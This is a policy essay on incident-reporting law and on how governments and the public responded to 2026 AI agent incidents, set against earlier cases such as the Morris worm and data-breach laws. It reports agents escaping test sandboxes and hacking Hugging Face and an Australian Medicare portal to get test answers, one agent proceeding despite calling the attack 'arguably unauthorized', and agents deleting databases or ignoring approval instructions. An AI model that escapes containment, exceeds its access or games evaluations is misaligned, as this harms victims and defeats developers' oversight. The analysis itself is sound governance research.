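In April 2002 hackers got into a California state data centre that held the names and social security numbers of about 265,000 state employees, including the governor and members of the legislature. The state took weeks to discover the break-in, then more than two weeks to tell the employees. The legislature passed a law that year requiring organisations to inform Californians whose unencrypted personal data had been stolen. It took effect in July 2003.

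Other states showed little interest until early 2005, when the data broker ChoicePoint admitted selling personal records to criminals posing as businesses. It first notified only Californians, as California law required. People elsewhere asked why they had no such right, and within a few years most states had a similar law. Alabama was the last to pass one, in 2018.

Data-breach notification laws mostly put duties on the organisation that held the data rather than on the hacker, so they can be enforced without tracing the hacker. They also require little, since a company that has written to the victims has met its obligation even if its security was poor.

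### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that was meant to copy itself quietly and count the computers on the early internet. A mistake in the code made it copy itself far too often, and within hours it had slowed about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network, until they were useless. Administrators at a few universities analyzed the program overnight and sent one another advice through whatever channels still worked, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

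They had succeeded largely because they knew each other's phone numbers. At a meeting five days later, officials and researchers agreed that somebody should be in charge of the response next time. Five weeks after the worm's release, the government announced the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. It began with four part-time workers, some with no background in security.

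Such teams did not form a network that could work together until about 2005. When the Melissa virus spread in 1999, much of the world still had no team to call. The historians Rebecca Slayton and Brian Clarke concluded that the difficulty was trust more than technology, because a team that shares details of an attack has to know that the recipient won't leak or misuse them. The founders had relied on personal friendships, which could not grow as fast as the internet.

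The norm against releasing such programs was also slow to form. A commission at Cornell accused Morris of "reckless disregard" for the consequences but noted that the programmers around him had no clear rules on security. Some experts told reporters they would hire him. A court convicted him in 1990 and sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine of about $10,000.

### What the exceptions share

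The table compares these four cases with the three in which people died.

| Case | Dread | Clear culprit | Cheap to obey | Few firms | Industry at risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Some | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Strict treaty |
| Three Mile Island | Strong | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Strict rules |
| Data breaches | Little | The company, rarely the hacker | Yes | No | No | Strict rules, but only on disclosure |
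| Morris worm | Little | Yes | The first team, but not the network | No | No | Quick start, slow growth |
| Coal mine disasters | Strong near the mine | Yes | No | No | No | Strict laws, brief drop in accidents |
| Road deaths | Little | Often only a driver | Partly | Carmakers, but not drivers | No | Stricter for carmakers than for drivers |
| Workplace deaths | Little | Yes | No | No | No | Weak penalties |

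Dread can lead to new rules even without casualties. It helped to do so after Three Mile Island, when people pictured a far worse accident than the one that had occurred. But data breach laws spread even though hardly anybody dreaded the theft of a personnel file.

A clear culprit seems to help produce strong rules but is not enough. Carmakers faced little regulation until Nader gave the public someone to blame. The employer in a workplace death is known from the start, yet still faces at most six months in jail. The number of firms doesn't determine whether strong rules appear either. Two of the four exceptions involved a small group that regulators or competitors could watch, but data breach laws cover almost every business that keeps customer records.

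The cost of the rules fits the cases better. The ozone treaty and the breach laws required little of the firms they covered. The worm is the clearest case, because it led to a small office within weeks but to an expensive international network only after more than fifteen years. Nuclear companies accepted costly inspections because they thought another accident would cost them more. Employers and drivers have never faced a comparable threat.

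This fits Wilson's theory that rules fail when the people who must pay for them are organised and determined to resist. Deaths can overcome such resistance, as they did in the mines, especially when many people die at once. Where resistance is weak, a frightening or embarrassing event without deaths may be enough to bring about rules.

Seven cases can't establish this, and the four exceptions are famous because they succeeded. A fairer sample would include the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax, which exposed the personal data of about 147 million Americans. The culprit was known and the public was furious. Congress made it free for people to freeze their credit records, which cost the bureaus some fees, but it did not pass a national law on how companies must protect personal data, which would have cost thousands of companies much more.

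## How AI laws define a reportable incident

Data breach laws require a company to tell people about a stolen file even if the theft injured nobody. The first laws on serious AI incidents mostly require a report only when there is a certain level or kind of harm, called the reporting threshold. In July 2025 China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Three American states have since followed. The definitions in these laws are fairly direct evidence of what lawmakers count as harm, although bargaining with industry also shaped the wording.

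### California's four kinds of incident

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Only a handful of models are that large, but the law reaches any such developer whose models Californians can use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The law's full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report:

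1. Somebody gets unauthorised access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this causes death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
3. Loss of control of the model causes death or bodily injury.
4. The model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

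A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, evades the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

The catastrophic risk test treats one casualty as equivalent to a loss of about $20 million, several times the value that British transport planners put on preventing a death. The rule on loss of control gives casualties far more weight. A developer must report an incident in which a model escapes its control and breaks a technician's finger with a robot, but not one in which the model escapes and wipes out $900 million of data, unless the model also deceived the developer. The developer is equally easy to identify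 in both cases, so the difference supports the casualty explanation.

Large losses without casualties can still be reportable. If an unsupervised agent carried out a theft like the one from Bybit in 2025, which cost the exchange $1.5 billion, the agent's developer would have to report it. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover, which cost well over $1 billion, is a harder case because most of that was lost production, which a lawyer could argue is not damage to property.

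Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that only the rule on deception can require a developer to report an event before it hurts anyone or costs anything. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, is much broader and includes any "near harm event".

### New York, Illinois and the EU

The RAISE Act that the New York legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. It also treated a model acting without a user's request as a reportable incident if this gave clear evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes before signing the bill, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) uses California's four kinds of incident instead, so it no longer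 includes the rule that might have covered some breakouts.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies the same definition. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. That was ten days before Hugging Face disclosed its breach.

The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident". It means an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

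- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report such incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must report mostly to national authorities. EU lawmakers have postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Predictable Paths*).

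| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same definition | 72 hours after the developer establishes, or has good reason to believe, that one occurred | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same definition | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe that one occurred | January 2027 |
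| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incident | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | Main requirements from December 2027 or August 2028 |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. None has a similar rule for financial loss. A developer that learns its agent is emptying a bank's accounts has the usual 15 days or 72 hours to report it, even though a quick warning might let the bank protect the remaining money.

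The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets shorter reporting deadlines for some harms without casualties than for deaths. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, developers that sign the code have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days to report a death. The order probably reflects urgency more than how serious the harm is, since officials can still contain a breach but cannot undo a death. Even so, the code shows that regulators can treat harm without casualties as urgent.

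The EU's definition is broader than the American one but also vaguer. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has widely criticised the definition's undefined terms. The journalist Maximilian Henning notes in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the law does not make clear how severe an incident must be to be reportable.

### One break-in under each law

Suppose a developer is testing an agent that runs on a large unreleased model. The agent finds a way onto the internet, breaks into another company's server, copies some technical files and leaves. It injures nobody, and the other company spends $300,000 on repairs. This is roughly what happened at Hugging Face in July 2026.

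Under the American laws, the incident is not any of the first three kinds. The agent carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, but $300,000 is 0.03% of the $1 billion threshold. Even if the files were a rival laboratory's model weights, the theft would count under the first kind only if it led to an injury.

The remaining category is deception. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Arnold and Llerena applied its conditions to the Hugging Face breach. They thought the agents might have deceived their developer by getting around its restrictions to obtain the answers to a test. But the agents might also have simply used every available means, and the public evidence did not show whether they tried to hide their actions. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because the test was designed to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a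 real company. Arnold and Llerena considered the last condition the hardest to meet, because a breach with little financial damage and no injuries is far from a catastrophe.

If the agent had falsified the logs that its developer uses to monitor it, the developer would find it much harder to deny deception but could still argue that the risk of catastrophe had not increased. If the agent had deceived only the owner of the server, the deception condition would not be met, because the law counts only deception of the developer. Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that no breakout so far has clearly met the American definition.

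Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. Fischer and Presta think the breach arguably falls outside the Act's definition of a serious incident because it caused none of the four listed outcomes. The Commission's guidance, which is not binding, includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that the breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI reported it to the AI Office, but that does not settle whether it had to.

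*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they also disagree about whether the Act covers escaped agents at all. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A developer could say that our break-in happened during an exempt test. A regulator could reply that the test was no longer confined to the laboratory once the agent entered someone else's server. But the Act defines real-world testing as something a developer does on purpose to gather data, which does not describe an escape very well.

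If the copied files contained customers' personal details, the case for reporting would be much stronger, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. The company that owned the server would normally have to tell a data protection authority within 72 hours, and American breach notification laws might require it to write to its customers. The company would then have a clearer duty to report than the developer whose agent broke in.

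Developers also risk smaller fines in America than in the EU if they fail to report an incident. Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The EU's maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*.

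### Hacking without a hacker who meant to

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. In 1986 Congress changed "knowingly" to "intentionally" in the offence of obtaining information through such access, partly to protect people who accessed somebody else's files by mistake.

In our example, the agent cannot be a defendant because software is not a legal person. The engineers who started the test intended the agent to stay inside it. A prosecutor could prove unauthorised access to the server, but not that any person intended it. Britain's Computer Misuse Act raises the same difficulty, since its basic offence requires that a person intend to gain access and know that the access is unauthorised.

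The closest precedent is probably the Morris worm case. Morris argued on appeal that he had not meant to cause damage, but in 1991 the court held that prosecutors only had to prove that he intended the unauthorised access, and he had written the worm to enter other people's computers. A developer that tells an agent to break into a competitor's server is in the same position, but one that tells an agent to get a high score on a test is not, even if the agent does the same damage.

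However, a company whose agents have broken out several times looks wilfully blind if it runs the same test again without better barriers. American courts often accept wilful blindness as a substitute for knowledge, but it is less clear that they would accept it as a substitute for intent. The Act fits better when a company deliberately sends an agent somewhere it is unwelcome. Amazon relied on the Act in November 2025 when it sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped on Amazon's site for Perplexity's users.

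The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that AI programs are risky agents without intentions, and that instead of looking for intent, the law should hold the people and companies behind them to objective standards of behaviour. Negligence law already works much like this. The owner of a hacked server can at least try to sue the company behind the agent for negligence, so Fischer and Presta probably go too far for civil law in writing that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents hack someone.

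Someone who kills through recklessness can be guilty of manslaughter without having meant to hurt anyone, but an engineer whose recklessness lets an agent copy a company's files has usually committed no computer crime. So prosecutors could consider a manslaughter charge if an agent's breakout killed a patient, but not if it only stole data. This supports the casualty explanation, though it concerns the law as written, not how people feel.

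### High thresholds

The best argument for high thresholds is that agents often break small rules, so a low threshold could produce more reports than officials can review. Suppose a developer's agents carry out ten million tasks a day and attempt something forbidden in one of every 100,000. That makes 100 incidents a day, or 36,500 a year. If an official spends half an hour on each, one developer's reports would occupy about ten people full time, and most would describe minor violations, such as an agent trying to open a locked folder.

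High thresholds also protect the incentive to look for problems. Arnold and Llerena warn that a developer that must report everything it finds may test less thoroughly, although they think minimum testing standards could prevent this. And a narrow law is easier to pass. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader California AI safety bill in 2024. SB 53 was much narrower and took a "very light-touch approach", according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The power explanation also accounts for some of the wording, because companies that want few reports have good reason to support a test that few incidents can meet.

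The main objection to a high threshold is that it produces reports when officials need them least. An incident that kills more than 50 people will be in the news long before the 15-day deadline, so the report will add little to what the government already knows. But the developer may be the only one who knows about a break-in that causes no casualties. California's legislature wrote that timely reports would help the government respond when advanced models develop dangerous capabilities, yet most of its definition of a reportable incident applies only after serious harm.

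Arnold and Llerena add that the law puts the steps in the wrong order. To know whether it must report at all, a developer first has to determine whether the model deceived it and whether the risk of catastrophe has grown, which are questions that an investigation could answer. They also point out that the required report takes little effort, since it contains little more than a date and a short description.

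The burden of reading thousands of trivial reports justifies a filter, but the filter need not be based on injury. A rule could instead cover only forbidden acts that reach a computer outside the company. If one act in a thousand did, the rule would cut the 36,500 reports to about 37 a year and still cover our break-in.

Lowering the thresholds would do less to strengthen public condemnation, because all three states exempt the reports from their public records laws. Each state will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Officials could learn about a breakout within days, but the public might wait a year or more to read about it, and would not learn the company's name.

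## How governments and the public responded to the AI agent incidents of 2026

No breakout of 2026 clearly met the American definition of a reportable incident, so people outside the AI companies found out in other ways. Some victims noticed the intrusion themselves, some developers came forward, and one breakout came to light after a newspaper asked about it. Most of the news came weeks or months after the breakouts.

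### What the agents reached and who knew when

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with its usual safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got out of their isolated test environment and searched other organisations' computers for the answers to the test. From 10 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and got credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some of them copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI (2026) reported in a notice updated in late July that the agents also used four accounts on other online services. The breach injured nobody and did not affect OpenAI customers' data.

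Hugging Face's staff detected the intrusion, contained it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. The company connected its agents with the intrusion the next day and publicly admitted its involvement on 21 July. It had been unaware of the breach for about a week, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, one of several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

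The victim noticed before the developer did, but the developer identified the culprit just five days after Hugging Face's announcement. Jaguar Land Rover has waited far longer for an official answer about who was responsible.

The Australian case took much longer to come out. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed the address where the agency in charge of Medicare takes security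 tips from the public, and staff opened the message a day and a half later.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the breach on 24 September, 97 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find it and at least another 29 to report it. The warning then took nine days to get from the inbox that received it to the prime minister's office, and the public heard five days later. OpenAI's long post of 26 August about Hugging Face did not mention the portal, although the company had known about the breach for two weeks.

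The agent read program files and settings and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The portal held totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

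Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. Responsibility is harder to assign here than in the OpenAI cases, because one company built the model and another ran the test. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that its Claude model had also reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Most of the reported attacks by agents exposed no personal data, according to Fischer and Presta.

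These cases are a tiny part of the total. On 26 September Axios reported tens of thousands of episodes of agent misconduct, most with no known harm outside the companies. The large number is unsurprising because agents do so much work. Misconduct in one run out of 100,000 would produce 10,000 episodes in a billion runs. But companies may not know about harm they haven't looked for. For almost two months, the Medicare breach would have counted as an episode with no known harm because OpenAI had not looked.

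### What the companies did

OpenAI's own response has probably hindered it more than any government action. It quarantined the research model that drove the Hugging Face breach, which it called a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it planned to release. On 26 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Staff who receive a severe alert must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

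OpenAI had selfish reasons for the pause, since the same agents had gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters. The pause resembles the nuclear industry's self-policing after Three Mile Island, except that nuclear companies inspected one another. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, and they published a 91-page report. But according to Fortune, it asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. That excludes the warning signs in May and the week after 13 July, when agents were still moving through OpenAI's internal network.

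Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, was forgiving, saying "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, The Record reported. His company may also have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI, a leading developer that gave it access to models for defending its systems. Still, Schein and Gray's theory predicts roughly this reaction from a victim when nobody meant any harm.

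In its written reasoning, one agent noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on, while another called the intrusion "clearly unethical" and refused to take part. If an employee had written the first note, a jury would probably conclude that he knew what he was doing. In experiments by Bigman and colleagues, people were less outraged by a discriminating algorithm because they saw no prejudice in it. Notes like these could weaken that excuse for agents, regardless of what they show about the software's inner workings.

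### Australia

Albanese rebuked OpenAI on the day he announced the breach. He told its chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern" and complained that the company had taken far too long to inform his government. Marles compared the agent to someone climbing a low fence, and said the worrying part was that nobody had asked it to. An inquiry was to consider whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI with a crime.

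On 10 November, less than seven weeks after its rebuke, the Australian government accepted all 18 of the inquiry's recommendations and announced a dedicated AI safety regulator, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The regulator would be able to penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. Ministers plan to introduce the legislation in 2027. They have not yet said how large the penalties will be, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

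The recommendations include a new offence of "failure to prevent". A company would commit it if a model it had developed caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone intended the intrusion, which is the main obstacle under existing hacking laws. Much would depend on how the law defines harm, since a definition limited to injuries would not cover the Medicare breach.

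The cybersecurity minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The remark is grafting in Price's sense, because it borrows the rule that people who handle guns are responsible for accidents.

Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor, so the response was out of proportion to the damage. But Australia was already inclined to regulate technology. It created an online safety commissioner in 2015 and barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms in December 2025. The government was also preparing national AI standards. Birkland found that events change policy most when people have proposals ready, and the Medicare breach seems to fit that pattern.

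The breach has not led to any charges, although several Australian AI experts had called for prosecution. It is unclear whether OpenAI broke any Australian law, and Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether that was why the company had not been prosecuted. A new offence would normally apply only to later conduct, so OpenAI, whose agent prompted the law, will probably never be punished under it for this breach. The government's review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, treats the incident mainly as an early test of the state's readiness.

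### The European Commission

The European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, disclosed the requests at a summit in Dublin in mid-October and said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Journalists and analysts have often overstated how far the Commission has gone. Constantin wrote in October that the office was investigating both companies, and Fischer and Presta wrote in November that it had opened an investigation.

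On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers, Stanciuc writes. Formal proceedings could lead to a fine of up to $900 million for a company that sells $30 billion a year.

The Commission's case would have to overcome the AI Act's exemption for research. Stanciuc reports that it might do so by treating the breakouts as evidence that the companies had failed to assess the risks of their internal research. The timing may also be a problem, because the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, about three weeks after agents broke into Hugging Face. Lawyers for the company behind the agents will presumably raise this.

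### The United States

The American government has mainly obtained promises from companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the administration released on 29 September. They committed to four layers of controls and audits. Fischer and Presta discuss the accord as a form of self-governance and note that no federal law clearly requires companies even to report a breakout.

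A few days earlier, Altman and the heads of other large AI companies had asked the United Nations to regulate their technology, which no ransomware gang has done. The executives may sincerely fear what they are building, but large companies also benefit from rules that they helped write and that smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone beyond persuasion. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Companies must answer such demands, but they are not penalties. The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices, so it would probably have to argue that the companies had misled customers about safety, or that poor containment was itself unfair. American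 prosecutors took a similar approach to Volkswagen, punishing it for lying about emissions but not for the deaths those emissions were estimated to cause.

US states have been most active over a different harm. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida did so in June, according to Tech Policy Press. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. The defendant is as powerful and as easy to identify as in the Hugging Face case, but here the states went to court, and the alleged harms include deaths.

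This comparison supports the casualty explanation more than anything else in the 2026 record, but it is loose because the cases differ in other ways. Chatbot users are consumers, whom state attorneys general are responsible for protecting, while Hugging Face can hire its own lawyers. Bereaved families had also been complaining about chatbots for much longer.

The table separates what officials said from what they investigated and punished, as of early December 2026. It covers only the agent incidents.

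| | Statements and plans | Inquiries | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Rebuke by the prime minister; regulator and new law planned for 2027 | Review finished, 18 recommendations accepted | None |
| European Union | Commissioner's warning | Information requests; formal proceedings possible soon | None |
| US federal government | Accord with six companies | FTC subpoenas and demands for testimony | None reported |

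### What the polls asked

American polls in the autumn found widespread worry about AI. A poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) came out on 18 September, before the Australian breach was public. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and on the whole they wanted to slow AI development without stopping it. In an AP-NORC poll three weeks later, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

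Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked more detailed questions and published the answers on 30 September.

| Question, in substance | Answers |
|---|---|
| How concerned are you that future AI systems could threaten human survival? | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% |
| Will AI do more harm or more good in your day-to-day life? | More harm 53%, more good 34% |
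| Which concerns you more? | Humans using AI to harm humanity 52%, autonomous AI agents harming humanity 33% |
| Should AI developers have to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development? | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
| How much do you trust the leaders of AI companies? | A lot 3%, some 21%, not much 29%, none 45% |

In a Quinnipiac poll that offered four options for the pace of AI development, 30% of respondents chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down.

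These results don't show what the public thinks of breakouts. To answer the survival question, people had to imagine a disaster far worse than anything an agent has done. Only a third were more worried about autonomous agents than about people misusing AI, even after a summer of news about rogue agents. People can also support safety standards in a poll without giving anything up, as they can in the vignette experiments, although Quinnipiac did at least mention slower development as a drawback.

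None of the polls isolates the effect of the incidents. The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is Quinnipiac's question about daily life, whose results were "little changed" since 30 March, before any of these breaches. The difference between two polls of 1,500 people has a margin of error of about 3.6 percentage points, so a small shift could have gone unnoticed. A larger problem is that people could be angry about an agent hacking a data company and still give the same answer, because they may think the breach has nothing to do with their daily lives.

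A better test would be an experiment inside a poll. Pollsters could give a random group of respondents a short account of the Hugging Face breach before asking whether regulators should fine the developer. They could give another group a version in which the same breach shut down a hospital's systems and killed a patient. Comparing the first group with respondents who read no account would measure the effect of the incident, and comparing the two groups that read accounts would measure the effect of a death.

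### Does alarm without a death refute the casualty explanation?

Within five months of the first known breach, the developer most involved had halted its biggest training run, six companies had signed an accord at the White House, and Australia had promised a regulator, although no one had been killed or injured. A strict version of the casualty explanation predicts a weak response in such a case, which was wrong here if promised laws and public rebukes count as a response.

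People may have been responding to deaths they expected, which would be consistent with the casualty explanation. Albanese said that a similar breach in other areas might have more serious implications, and Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival. People also pictured a worse accident after Three Mile Island, and the control group in the film experiment by Shandler and colleagues pictured a deadly attack. If people reacted to the breakouts in the same way, imagined casualties can cause alarm as real ones do. Governments might still respond to an agent that only steals money as leniently as they do to other thefts.

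This reply is plausible, but it greatly weakens the casualty explanation. If a frightening forecast can substitute for a visible victim, campaigners and officials don't have to wait for a disaster, and the ozone treaty is no longer an exception.

The opposite reading is that 2026 repeated the history of state hacking, since the agent incidents have so far produced strong words and voluntary promises but no reported penalties. But hackers in Russia escape punishment because police cannot reach them, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have known offices, bank accounts and lawyers, so if governments don't punish them, it won't be because they couldn't trace them.

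It is also too early to read much into the lack of penalties. Network Rail's fine came three years after the Carmont derailment, and Volkswagen pleaded guilty more than a year after regulators exposed its cheating. Suppose we start with even odds that governments will treat agent breakouts firmly. If a firm government would have imposed a penalty within five months 10% of the time, and a lenient one 2% of the time, then the chance that governments are firm, given no penalty so far, is

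0.90 / (0.90 + 0.98) ≈ 48%

which is hardly any change from 50%. Now suppose that within three years a firm government would have imposed a penalty 80% of the time and a lenient one 20% of the time. If there is still no penalty by the summer of 2029, the same calculation gives 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80) = 20%. The inputs are guesses, but any reasonable guesses would give the same pattern, in which five months of silence means little and three years would mean a lot.

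### Facts that would decide between them

The Commission's decision will probably come first. If it issued a fine over the Hugging Face breach, it would be punishing a powerful company for a harm without casualties, which would be evidence against both the casualty and power explanations. A decision to drop the case would be harder to interpret, because the research exemption might fully explain it. If the Commission concluded that the Act applied but accepted promises instead of a fine, the comparison with state hacking would be much stronger.

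Australia's bill will show whether lawmakers want to punish breakouts or only to prevent deaths. If the maximum penalty applies to any serious unauthorised access, the bill would set a strong norm against a harm without casualties. If the heavy penalties apply only where somebody dies or could have died, the bill would fit the explanation that strong norms depend on casualties, even though a breach that hurt nobody prompted it.

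A similar breakout by a small company's agent would help show whether the response in 2026 was weak because of OpenAI's power or because there were no casualties. If regulators fined the small company after only questioning OpenAI, they would be deferring to OpenAI's size. The most direct test would be the first death that investigators clearly trace to a breakout, provided the developer had made the same mistakes as OpenAI did in July. If prosecutors brought charges within months, the absence of deaths would explain the weak response in 2026.

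The response to repeated harmless incidents would also help show why people were alarmed. If they were alarmed because they expected deaths, their alarm should fade as one breakout after another hurts nobody. If they think breaking into someone else's computer is wrong in itself, a company's tenth breakout should anger them more than its first.

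## Small harms spread across many people by AI agents, and the response to expect

Most people are more likely to lose something to an ordinary agent that works for them or for a company they deal with than to a breakout. In April 2026 a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 misunderstood a routine task and deleted the whole database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with all its backups. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written summary of press reports.

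*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes similar cases. An agent called OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta, even though she had told it to wait for her approval. She thought it lost that instruction when it summarised its conversation history. Another agent got a folder's path wrong and erased a user's home directory. None of these losses comes near the American reporting thresholds.

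### What the registries count

Counts of AI agent incidents vary widely by source. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 incidents since 2022 when Mawson (2026) described it in October in *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) verified 244 from less than two years. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News.

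*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most carefully documented list of incidents. It began with 602 candidates, merged duplicates and required a quotation from a source for each event, which left 487 records. In 336 of these a generative AI system itself took the action, and in 81 of those (24%) somebody suffered a real loss.

That percentage is a poor measure of how dangerous agents are. Across the whole registry, 285 records come from researchers who reported a flaw or demonstrated an attack, and only five of those involved real harm. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records. Without the ten largest sources, the share with real harm rises from 24% to 40%.

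The 92 cases in which the system did the wrong thing with no attacker involved matter more for norms. Somebody suffered a real loss in 87 of them. The public has no hacker to blame, so it has to blame the user, the developer or nobody.

The registry has a serious gap in how it records small losses spread over many people. Kumar and colleagues give each event one record however many victims it had, and their sources rarely state the size of the loss. An agent that deletes one man's emails therefore counts the same as one that overcharges a million customers. They searched in English. Their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they disclose.

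A language model rated 79% of the complaints in Reward Hacking in the Wild as negligible or minor, 17% as costly to put right, and 3.4% (121 complaints) as irreversible or critical. Nobody verified the complaints. They come from places where programmers talk to each other, such as GitHub, so they probably miss harms to other people, such as a pensioner whose AI agent paid for the wrong flight.

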